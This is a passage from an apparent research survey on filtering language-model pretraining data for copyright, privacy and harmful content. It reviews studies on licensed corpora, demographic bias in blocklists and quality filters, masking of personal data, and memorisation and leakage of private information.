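The filter does little harm partly because it misses a lot of the text it is meant to remove. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of the corpus for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with pages from three large sites. The table gives the share of documents with a match.

| Source of the matching text | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
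| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Filtering removed only a quarter of the New York Times matches. The team read the remaining ones and found that many were articles republished on other sites. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly references to other websites, so not every match is a copy. Fan and colleagues think republication also helps explain why removing the news sites harmed the model so little, since the model could learn the same facts elsewhere. If so, the harm was small partly because the filter missed these copies, and a filter that caught them would probably harm the model more.

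A pipeline could catch more copies by grouping duplicates before it deletes any of them, then removing the whole group if any member came from a site that had opted out. This would find near-identical reposts but not paraphrases, and it would also delete articles that another site had republished with permission.

Leaked text is harder to trace. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether models recognised passages from O'Reilly Media's technical books, which have free previews and paid sections. All the tested books were in LibGen, a pirate library, so a developer could have obtained the paid text without passing the paywall. The evidence that this happened is weak. A first comparison suggested a significant difference in recognition between paid and free passages, but a comparison with closely matched controls did not confirm it.

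### Building only from openly licensed text

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that no rights holder can opt out every copy of a work, or opt out with every AI developer. Developers can avoid this problem by using only text that copyright doesn't cover or that its owner has released under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse it.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and code. For ordinary web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. This produced many false positives, because a page may credit one openly licensed photograph while the text around it remains under copyright. They therefore checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept only those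 where the licence covered everything. This improves precision but lowers recall, since it excludes every openly licensed page on a smaller site.

A licence can also be false, as in "license laundering", where someone who doesn't own a work reposts it under an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues rejected the scientific catalogue OpenAlex and a set of video transcripts called YouTube Commons because they could not be confident that the copyright holders had supplied the licences. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) used both for a multilingual collection of about two trillion tokens. The two projects had nearly the same rule but disagreed about which sources satisfied it, even though licences are among the most explicit signals of provenance.

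Kandpal and colleagues tested their corpus, the Common Pile, by training models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on other openly licensed collections on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, which is mostly unlicensed, did best on most tests, although the Common Pile model won on academic knowledge. It did much worse on everyday common sense, and Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the corpus has too little text from sources such as personal blogs and hobby sites, whose writers rarely attach a licence.

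A 7-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens of the Common Pile beat older models with similar compute budgets on more than half the tests. But the supply of text is limited, so a second model, trained on two trillion tokens, had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, outperformed both.

Langlais and colleagues also acknowledge that Common Corpus alone can support only fairly small models. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model nearly matched Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 on grammar in many languages (0.797 against 0.799). When choosing the right ending for a story, their model scored 0.526 and Gemma 3 scored 0.594, where guessing would score 0.5.

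An open licence determines who may copy a text, but it doesn't show whether the people described in the text agreed to appear in it. American court opinions are in the public domain, and the Common Pile includes millions of pages of them. A judgment that disclosed Keller's diagnosis would qualify for inclusion. The Common Pile's pipeline masks email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which would leave the diagnosis visible.

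### Learning norms from the courts

Courts have long had to decide which personal facts to publish. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers learn from those decisions instead of inventing their own rules. They collected about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources.

Some of the courts' rules are simple enough to program. For example, American federal courts remove dates of birth and account numbers from public filings, even if the information is already public elsewhere. Other decisions depend on the case. American courts usually name the people in a lawsuit but may allow a pseudonym for someone who alleges a sexual assault, whereas German courts remove identifying details from all published judgments. Henderson and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the case-by-case decisions from the published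 text.

The first experiment used decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, an American body that refers to some applicants by full name and others by initials. The team split the decisions into paragraphs, masked every reference to the applicant, and trained a small language model to predict whether the applicant should have a pseudonym. The model reached an F1 of about 0.8 on paragraphs held back from training.

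How good an F1 of 0.8 is depends on the share of paragraphs, p, that came from cases with pseudonyms. A model that always recommended a pseudonym would have a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 would be 2p/(1 + p). If two-thirds of the paragraphs came from such cases, this useless model would also score 0.8.

A follow-up gives better evidence that the model had learned something about the norm. The researchers removed names and pronouns from short biographies and added a sentence at the start of each. Sentences about seeking asylum or surviving torture made the model more likely to recommend a pseudonym, and sentences about committing a crime made it less likely. This matches federal rules, which protect information about asylum and torture claims but allow disclosure in connection with criminal proceedings.

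In a second experiment, the team took about 500 paragraphs from civil cases that used "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe" and made 100 versions of each with ordinary names. They compared the plausibility that two models assigned to each version, one trained on legal text and one standard. The legal model favoured the pseudonym by about three points more. It also favoured pseudonyms slightly too much in ordinary biographies, but an advantage remained after the team allowed for this.

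The same kind of fact can call for different treatment in different institutions. Physicians' names appeared in about 26% of decisions by an appeals board for injured federal workers but in only 0.36% of decisions by a board for veterans. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the public has a greater interest in the physicians in the workers' cases because fraud is more common in workers' compensation.

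Extending the method from courts to the whole internet is a bigger step, which Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) leaves to future work. A judge who grants a pseudonym has usually heard a request and knows facts that a single paragraph may not contain. Completely sealed cases are also missing from the public record, so a model can learn where courts hid a name but not what they considered too sensitive to publish at all.

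### Can models judge whether sharing was appropriate?

Current language models are far more capable than the small ones in *Pile of Law*, and researchers now test directly whether these models can apply contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on the norms of the setting. The tests take their right answers from different sources. According to *MPCI-Bench* (2026), ConfAIde and CI-Bench (both 2024) use invented scenarios, while PrivaCI-Bench (2025) draws on privacy statutes. PrivaCI-Bench also includes real court cases, for which the ruling determines the right answer (*Privacy Conductor*, 2026).

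The results are mixed. According to *Privacy Conductor*, models tested on ConfAIde often revealed information that they should have withheld in that context. *IDP-Bench* (2026) reports that models tested on CI-Bench could identify a context but struggled when a case covered several topics or moved from one context to another. It also describes PrivacyLens, a 2024 test in which leading models leaked private information in more than a quarter of interactions.

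Those models are now old, but newer models have shown similar problems in tests. In CIMemories, a 2025 test, models with a stored profile of a user often disclosed sensitive details that the task didn't require. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another sought it. The first model shared the information with recipients who needed it and were entitled to it, but also with recipients who weren't entitled to it. *Privacy Conductor* cites a test of workplace assistants in which larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Other work has reduced inappropriate disclosure by training models to reason about context.

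A model with a high leak rate could still be a good filter. Most of these failures occurred while a model was helping a user. *Capable but Careless* (2026), for instance, tests agents that operate several applications and must pass on some information while withholding the rest. A filter only has to classify text, with no user to help. PrivacyLens found that models often behave differently when they answer a question about privacy than when they carry out a task, so they may judge privacy better than their leak rates suggest.

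The tests are also easier than filtering in one way, because they include the elements that *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) lists: who is sharing what, with whom, for what purpose and on what terms. A scenario might be that a patient told a nurse about an illness and the nurse then told the patient's employer. When a pipeline collects a page, the new recipient is always a developer and the purpose is always training. The pipeline usually lacks the facts that vary between pages, such as who first shared the information and under what conditions.

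If the employer in that scenario then posted the diagnosis on a public website, the crawler would collect a page that doesn't mention the nurse. A more realistic test would give a model only the page's text, URL and date, and compare its classification with the terms on which the patient originally shared the information.

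## Whose writing do these filters remove by mistake?

A false positive rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups of writers. A filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable texts might flag 30% of those by one small group and only 0.2% of everyone else's. If the group wrote 1% of the texts, the overall rate would be

0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.5%,

and 60% of the wrongly deleted texts would be theirs.

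Such a gap can arise when a filter flags text for words associated with a group. Abuse aimed at gay people often contains the word "gay", but wedding announcements and health advice can contain it too. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces part of the problem to the labelled training examples for toxicity classifiers. In these examples, the "toxic" label often coincides with mentions of minority identities and with African American English, so a classifier can learn to treat both as signs of abuse.

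### The C4 blocklist

C4's developers used a cruder filter, deleting every document that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list.

The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8% of the documents and 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the documents that were kept, presumably because a longer text has more chances to include a listed word.

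Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the documents, and others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in deleted text. In a small sample they read, 22% of the deleted documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

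They also estimated each document's dialect with a classifier trained on tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. They recommended against using blocklists on web text.

The 42% is uncertain because the classifier behind it seems to mislabel many texts as African American Language. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers read C4 texts that the classifier had labelled as the dialect. The readers found recognisable features of it in 45% of the texts where the classifier was least sure, but in only 23% where it was surest. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. However, according to a separate tool that detects grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he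 running", all of those features became rarer after the blocklist was applied. This is fairly good evidence that the blocklist removes the dialect disproportionately, even if the 42% is wrong.

### What quality filters prefer

Quality filters can have a larger effect than a blocklist. According to the same imperfect classifier, African American Language makes up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset that scores well for educational value. Some of this thirtyfold drop must come from removing song lyrics and junk. But Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

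In an earlier study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues compared writers within a single genre. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher.

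Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, and going from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one raised it by about seven. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered far more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points above those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a score by five points. Articles from factual and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

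In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested six quality filters and four language detectors on 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations have more money for editing. One set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations', which tended to be shorter and more repetitive. A penalty for "I" in school newspapers evidently doesn't mean that filters disadvantage personal sites across the web.

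Geography mattered most for the language detectors, which developers use to keep only English pages. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but contained foreign names that led the detector to misclassify them. Lucy and colleagues found that Asian sites still scored lowest after adjusting for topic and length. They found no significant link with a country's GDP.

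*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that adapting an English classifier to other languages adds no regional or cultural bias, provided that the original classifier and the text representations it uses are unbiased. The school newspaper results suggest that this condition is hard to meet. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found a similar pattern in captioned images, where a standard filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions.

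### Seven filters on the same text

These studies used different corpora and different groups, so their results are hard to compare. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on the same text. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to see which methods developers use, and found that recent reports often describe their filters too vaguely to reproduce.

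They then took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl. They used software to find the people named in these documents and look up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people. "Postcolonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

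| Filter | Western women | Western men | Postcolonial women | Postcolonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
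| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The five filters for harmful text removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men of the same origin in nine of ten comparisons, and the tenth was a tie. Origin had no consistent effect. For example, the C4 blocklist removed mentions of Western men more often than mentions of postcolonial men.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically worsen the underrepresentation of women. Their figures support this, but the change is tiny, and most of the imbalance exists before any filtering. Women account for 21.5% of mentions in the unfiltered samples and would account for 21.2% after the blocklist. The filter based on Reddit links would raise their share to 24.7%.

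Ordinary words on the lists help explain the errors. Two of the five most common matches from Hatebase, a list of hateful terms, were "slave" and "married to", which any history or biography might contain. But not all the deletions were accidental. Among Western women in the text flagged as harmful, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the samples as a whole.

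The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, and profanity-check flagged 90% of those too. But profanity-check flagged 36% of the 2,649 sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. By choosing one of these tools, a developer in effect chooses what counts as harmful and whose writing might be removed by mistake.

Quality filters were no substitute for tools that detect harmful text. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those the other tools flagged as harmful, so it was more likely to keep a harmful sentence than an ordinary one.

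### Words for groups

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) searched for words that name a gender or a nationality, because a database of notable people gives little information about everyone else. The C4 blocklist flagged 77% of the sentences with transgender terms and 49% of those with cisgender terms. It flagged 61% of the sentences with terms for women and 47% of those with terms for men. Two trained classifiers showed almost no difference between transgender and cisgender terms, so that gap depends on the choice of filter.

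These rates are far higher than those in the table because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. They don't measure how much of all writing about transgender people a pipeline would remove. The most extreme result, that the blocklist flagged 99% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, may be due to many copies of similar pages.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The team had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate for flagged text in general could be quite different. One filter had flagged a description of how to examine a wart, and a student objected that removing it would lose health information for people with warts.

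Better labels would help only where people agree on what the right label is. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Twenty-one annotators from those groups judged posts containing the slurs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Even when annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, their agreement on whether to report a post reached only 0.18. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, but the result suggests that recording who wrote a text would not settle how to label it.

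### Protecting people and erasing them

A filter for protected categories would also remove people's accounts of their own lives, even if it made no mistakes by its own standard. If it removed every page that links an identifiable person to a fact about health, sexuality or religion, it would delete the blog where Anna Keller, the invented patient, describes living with multiple sclerosis. A model could still learn the symptoms from medical articles, but it would have fewer accounts of how people explain the illness to their children or employers.

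These filters would probably remove more of some groups' writing than others'. A man who writes "my wife" and a man who writes "my husband" both reveal something about their sexual orientation, but the people who label training data are more likely to notice the second. A filter trained on those labels would protect gay men from exposure, but it would remove their accounts of ordinary life from the corpus while keeping other men's. Classifiers that can't distinguish personal facts from general discussion of a sensitive topic would also remove the general discussion.

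Some evidence suggests that filtering leaves models worse at handling text about minorities. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without documents that Perspective had scored as toxic. Without the filter, the model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). Filtering made predictions worse for every group, but more so for text about women and ethnic minorities and for tweets in African American English. This was a toxicity filter, so the result only suggests what a filter for health or religion might do.

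Lucy and colleagues point out that some creators would rather keep their work out of training data. A person whose diagnosis leaks may lose a job, while the harm from a less informed model is spread across everyone who shares the condition. It would be odd to expose Keller to that risk, without asking her, so that other patients can have a better informed model.

### Narrow filters and masked names

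Developers rarely have to choose between keeping a whole page and deleting it. They can use a narrower filter and remove details that identify a person while keeping the written account.

The evidence for narrow filters is best for sexual content, where the C4 blocklist did much of its damage. HarmFormer, the classifier that Mendu and colleagues trained to separate discussion of a harm from promotion of it, had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88 on sexual content. Training on the new labels seems to matter more than the choice of model. On the same team's test pages, HateBERT, an older hate speech classifier, had an F1 of 0.39 before retraining and 0.81 after, though part of that gain came from learning kinds of harm it had never covered. The tests did not report errors by group. HarmFormer often flags pages that only report abuse, so people who write about attacks on their own community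 would still risk having their writing removed.

A masking tool must decide which names to hide. *ReCoPII* tested this on Korean documents from six domains, with labels that depend on how each detail relates to the people in the text. The four detectors that stayed within a set limit on leaks wrongly masked at most 5.04% of the details they should have kept and missed at most 4.18% of those they should have hidden. These results are encouraging, although the training method relies on sentences that a language model wrote and inserted.

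The text that replaces a name may matter too. In MIMIC-III, a widely used collection of hospital notes, placeholders for removed details make up 6% of the text. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) compared pretraining on these notes with pretraining on a copy that had realistic substitutes, and reports that its methods produced better models for finding personal details. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing later-stage training data, also uses invented names, on the grounds that blanks disrupt a document's structure. It gives each person the same false name throughout a document but chooses a new one for the next document, so that nobody can link the two. None of this work tested whether a model learns as much about people's lives from masked accounts as from the originals.

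Masking a name doesn't always hide the person, since details such as age and profession remain. Detectors also miss more names in some languages than in others, so masking would protect people unequally. And if Keller described her illness in a closed support forum, using the post without her name would still breach the terms on which she shared it.

Some people also want their names kept. Follow-up work to the blocklist study examined a sentence that mentions the late activist Sylvia Rivera alongside a drag queen. A pipeline that masked every name near a word for sexuality or gender would remove Rivera's name from accounts of a movement she helped to lead.

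## Does removing personal data stop a model from revealing it?

Developers remove personal data from a corpus mainly so that the model won't reveal it. Removal helps, but a model can still reveal a private fact after a filter catches a page that states it. The model may have memorised another copy, or it may guess the fact from cues in the user's prompt or infer it from text that never states it. Filtering can prevent much of the memorisation, but little of the guessing and almost none of the inference.

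### From the corpus to the output

Repetition is the main reason a model memorises a passage. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured this by pretraining pairs of models on the same web corpus and adding extra text for one model in each pair. The added text included short biographies with nine details each, such as a birthday, a university and an email address, and each biography was repeated up to 256 times. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model supplied missing details with nearly 100% accuracy if the attacker already knew most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name.

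The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. A smaller model had forgotten the inserted text by the end of training if the text appeared only in the first quarter. Placing all the copies in the last quarter made it memorise more than spreading them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend using large corpora and placing sensitive text early in training.

Deleting exact duplicates is not enough to stop a model from revealing personal data. Models trained on paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies could still supply the details. At high repetition, the larger model trained on paraphrases revealed more than its counterpart trained on identical copies when the attacker knew only a name.

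Repetition also affects how much an imperfect filter helps. Suppose 16 pages contain someone's address and a filter catches 95% of addresses. On average, fewer than one copy survives. But if the pages are nearly identical, the filter will probably make the same decision on all of them, so about 5% of such addresses will survive in all 16 copies.

A model can complete personal data correctly by using clues in the prompt rather than memory. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three older multilingual models on contact details from their training data in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The team then measured how much of each answer appeared in the prompt, dividing the longest run of characters shared by the prompt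 and the answer by the length of the answer. The average was 0.90 for the email addresses that the model got right and 0.50 for the rest. Among prompts that gave away less than half of the answer, the success rate was close to zero.

When the prompt gave only a person's name or similar information, about 80% of the email addresses the models recovered used common public domains, mostly Gmail, and typically followed a pattern such as firstname.lastname. The models could also guess addresses that were not in their training data. No filter can prevent such guesses, but a person could make them just as easily. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the risk of memorisation. That seems right for contact details that appear only a few times, but the Hubble results show it doesn't hold for heavily repeated ones.

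Cues can also help an attacker recover details that a model did memorise. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested this with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They used medical conversations with invented patients, then tried to recover each patient's home city from the model. When they knew only the patient's name, the right city was among the top 50 guesses 15.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% before fine-tuning. When they also had a redacted copy of the conversation, the figures were 22.6% after fine-tuning and 8.0% before. A redacted document could help someone recover details from a model that had trained on the full version.

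### How one person's data affects another's

The risk to one person also depends on whose data is alongside theirs in the corpus. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron collection, each exactly once. They had first checked that the model could not already produce these addresses. To find leaks, they prompted the fine-tuned model with 25,000 ten-token snippets of web text and searched its continuations for the inserted addresses.

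One experiment used ten models. The first was trained on data containing 10% of the addresses, the second on data containing those plus another 10%, and so on. The model with all the addresses leaked 283 of them, while the model with half leaked 57. Models with more addresses had more to leak, but they also tended to leak more of the addresses they shared with models that had fewer. This happened in 41 of 45 comparisons, and the first 10% of addresses leaked up to about 7.5 times as often when the other 90% were in the data.

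These figures come from tests in which the model picked each token at random from the most likely candidates, as many chatbots do. When it always picked the most likely token, leaks still increased, but no faster than the number of addresses.

Similar names seem to be one cause, since training on one John's address can lead a model to reveal another John's. In a separate experiment, the team checked for leaks throughout training and found 177 addresses that the model revealed only after further training on other text. When they repeated the relevant stretch of training without text that contained matching names, all but 10 of the addresses stayed hidden.

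The team then deleted every address that the model had leaked, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the test with the same prompts. The new model leaked addresses that the first had not. The test stopped finding leaks after four rounds of deletion, though other prompts might still have revealed more. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. The team also retrained five models without deleting anything. These revealed fewer new addresses, so chance variation between training runs does not explain the result.

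Adding and deleting addresses both exposed other people, but the two results are compatible. The first experiment shows that the total number of leaks rises with the amount of personal data, and the second shows that deletion can change whose data leaks. A developer who removes half the addresses can expect far fewer leaks overall, but the new model may reveal some addresses that the old one did not. The newly leaked addresses had already been unusually easy for the first model to predict, so they were probably close to leaking before the deletion.

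Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) had described the same pattern in image classifiers, in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. Their attack tested whether an image had been in the training set of 50,000. At a setting that gave only one false positive per 10,000 images, it identified 1.5% of the training images. Most of these were among the 5,000 most exposed images, and the rate for the other 45,000 was only 0.1%. When the team deleted the 5,000 and retrained the model, the rate for the other 45,000 rose to 0.6%.

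Deleting 5,000 random images made almost no difference, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Carlini and colleagues also ruled out duplicates, measurement noise and limited model capacity. They think exposure is relative, in that the most unusual images are the easiest to recognise, and once those are deleted, the next most unusual become the easiest. An audit that finds a person's data safe may therefore no longer hold once the developer deletes someone else's data.

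### Predicting what a model will memorise

Ideally, we would know what a model will memorise before training it. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) showed in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* that this is often possible for fine-tuning. Their classifier uses how well a text compresses, how well the existing model predicts it, and how much a single training step on it improves that prediction. It learns from one earlier fine-tuning run which texts a model tends to memorise.

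To test the classifier, they removed the 128-token sequences it rated riskiest and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The table gives the percentage of sequences the model memorised.

| Dataset | Nothing removed | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 1% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
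|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (code) | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.04 | 1.87 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.87 | 4.54 | 4.32 | 2.90 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| PG-19 (old books) | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the riskiest 10% cut memorisation by 41% to 50% on code and conversations, and almost eliminated it on the other three datasets. Removing a random 10% changed memorisation by 7% or less. Removing the riskiest 10% had little effect on accuracy, which changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on five standard tests.

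The result for code may reflect an onion effect, in which the model memorises other sequences in place of those removed. In a separate test, the riskiest 10% of the code contained 86% of everything the model memorised, yet removing it cut memorisation by only half. But the two tests may have counted memorisation differently, and on WildChat the corresponding figures nearly match (37% and 41%).

Filtering by memorisation risk differs from filtering by category, because that risk has little to do with whether a text is private. Memorised sequences usually shared far more wording with the rest of the data than comparable sequences did. A software licence that appears in thousands of files is a typical case, and removing it protects nobody's privacy. A diagnosis that appears once might get a low risk score and stay in the data. A category filter would remove that diagnosis, but also many others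 that the model would never have repeated.

A developer could use both methods and remove only text that is both sensitive and likely to be memorised. That would reduce leaks while discarding little data, but it would not satisfy rules such as the GDPR's, which restrict the use of sensitive data whether or not a model reveals it. The classifier also predicts only word-for-word copying, and the paraphrased biographies in Hubble show that a model can learn a fact without memorising a particular sentence.

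The experiment is less informative about pretraining. Two of the three kinds of signal require a model that has already learned the language, which doesn't exist at the start of pretraining. A developer might be able to use an older model instead, since a classifier built for one family of models worked almost as well on others. Scoring a text takes about as much computing power as training the same model on it once, so the developer would need a much smaller model. A classifier built on a 0.5-billion-parameter model predicted quite well what a 14-billion-parameter model would memorise from web pages and code, but it did worse on conversations.

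Pretraining also lasts much longer, and the Hubble results suggest that a model may forget what it learned early on. A score based only on the text can't reflect when the model will see it. Borkar and colleagues note that earlier researchers found memorisation in pretraining hard to predict, even from smaller versions of the same model. Their own removal test also left out the Enron emails, the most obviously personal of their six datasets.

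### Deleting, masking or substituting

After finding personal data on a page, a developer can delete the whole page, delete only the identifier, replace it with a placeholder such as "PERSON", or replace it with a realistic false value. All four methods stop the model from learning that identifier from that page. They differ in how much of the other text they keep and in what the model learns from the altered text.

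In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared placeholders with substitutes. They fine-tuned two models on 5,000 invented patient records, plus 100 more in which the patient takes a medicine with a made-up name, such as Mabsartinib. They repeated some of these 100 up to 64 times. If a fine-tuned model assigns a high probability to "Mabsartinib" as the continuation of such a record, it must have memorised the name from the data.

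Masking the records with OpenAI's Privacy Filter hardly helped. When the records appeared many times, the models memorised the medicines about as well as they did without masking. This is a harsh test, because Privacy Filter is not designed to mark medicines. The result also doesn't show that the models could link a medicine to a named patient, since the filter should have removed the names. But a rare medicine, together with an age and a list of illnesses, may be enough to identify someone.

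A language model made the substitutes by rewriting each record and replacing every rare or distinctive detail with a plausible alternative. Fine-tuning on these substitutes greatly reduced memorisation, even of records that appeared 64 times, and the resulting models predicted new records almost as well as models trained on the originals. Rewriting without the instruction to replace distinctive details gave less protection.

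The comparison does not prove that substitutes alone work better than placeholders. The filter masked only identifiers, while the rewriting model replaced medicines as well as names. The model also rewrote each copy of a record separately, so different copies could receive different false values, which would break up the repetition. Substituting names alone probably gives much weaker protection. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) reports that replacing direct identifiers with pseudonyms did not stop a model from memorising indirect ones. *CuratorKIT*, the data-preparation toolkit that uses invented names, leaves dates unchanged by default because they matter in documents such as contracts.

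A model can also learn false information from the substitutes. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the rewriting model replaced Mabsartinib with imatinib, a cancer drug, although the patient's only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay.

A different side effect of placeholders is that models learn to write them. Furukawa and Oprea masked their medical and legal conversations with Presidio before fine-tuning. They gave the models tasks that required personal details, such as answering a question about a hospital from information in the prompt. The model trained on unmasked text never put a placeholder in its answers, while the model trained on masked text did so in 35.7% of medical answers and 15.2% of legal ones. Presidio had also missed nearly half of the locations, so the masked text still contained personal data.

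The table lists these results with those of the two studies on deletion. All the results concern fine-tuning, and the studies measure leakage differently, so the table is not a ranking.

| Operation | Effect on leakage | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the passage (Borkar and colleagues, 2026) | Exact copying fell by 41% to 100% when the riskiest 10% was removed | Test accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points |
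| Delete the identifier (Borkar and colleagues, 2025) | 57 addresses leaked instead of 283 when half were left out | Not reported |
| Insert a placeholder (Zhao and colleagues; Furukawa and Oprea) | Little change for rare details that the filter doesn't mark | Slightly worse predictions; placeholders in up to 36% of answers that needed personal details |
| Insert a substitute (Zhao and colleagues) | Large reduction when a model replaced all distinctive details | Slightly worse predictions; some false statements |

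### Inference from ordinary text

A model can also reveal something that no page in its training data states. Wei and colleagues tested a simple form of this by adding chats between invented characters with random usernames to the training data. They then described a character to the model and asked which of ten usernames belonged to it. The best accuracy was 34%, for chats repeated 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked to match a username to the right description instead, the model did little better than chance. The models were fairly small, and the team regards such results as a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

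A filter could have prevented this by removing the usernames, because the model would have had nothing to connect the chats to. But filtering could not prevent inferences from text that a user supplies later, because the model can make them without having seen anything about the person before. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer personal attributes from context even when a text contains no direct identifiers. Furukawa and Oprea cite research in which language models picked out clues to people's identities from large collections of text.

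Suppose Anna Keller, the invented patient with multiple sclerosis, writes under a pseudonym that she is always tired after her ocrelizumab infusion. The post contains no name and mentions no illness, so even a perfect identifier filter would leave it unchanged. But ocrelizumab treats multiple sclerosis, and a model that has learned this can infer her diagnosis. To prevent this, a developer would have to keep the model from learning what ocrelizumab treats.

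## What does a model stop knowing when a subject is filtered out?

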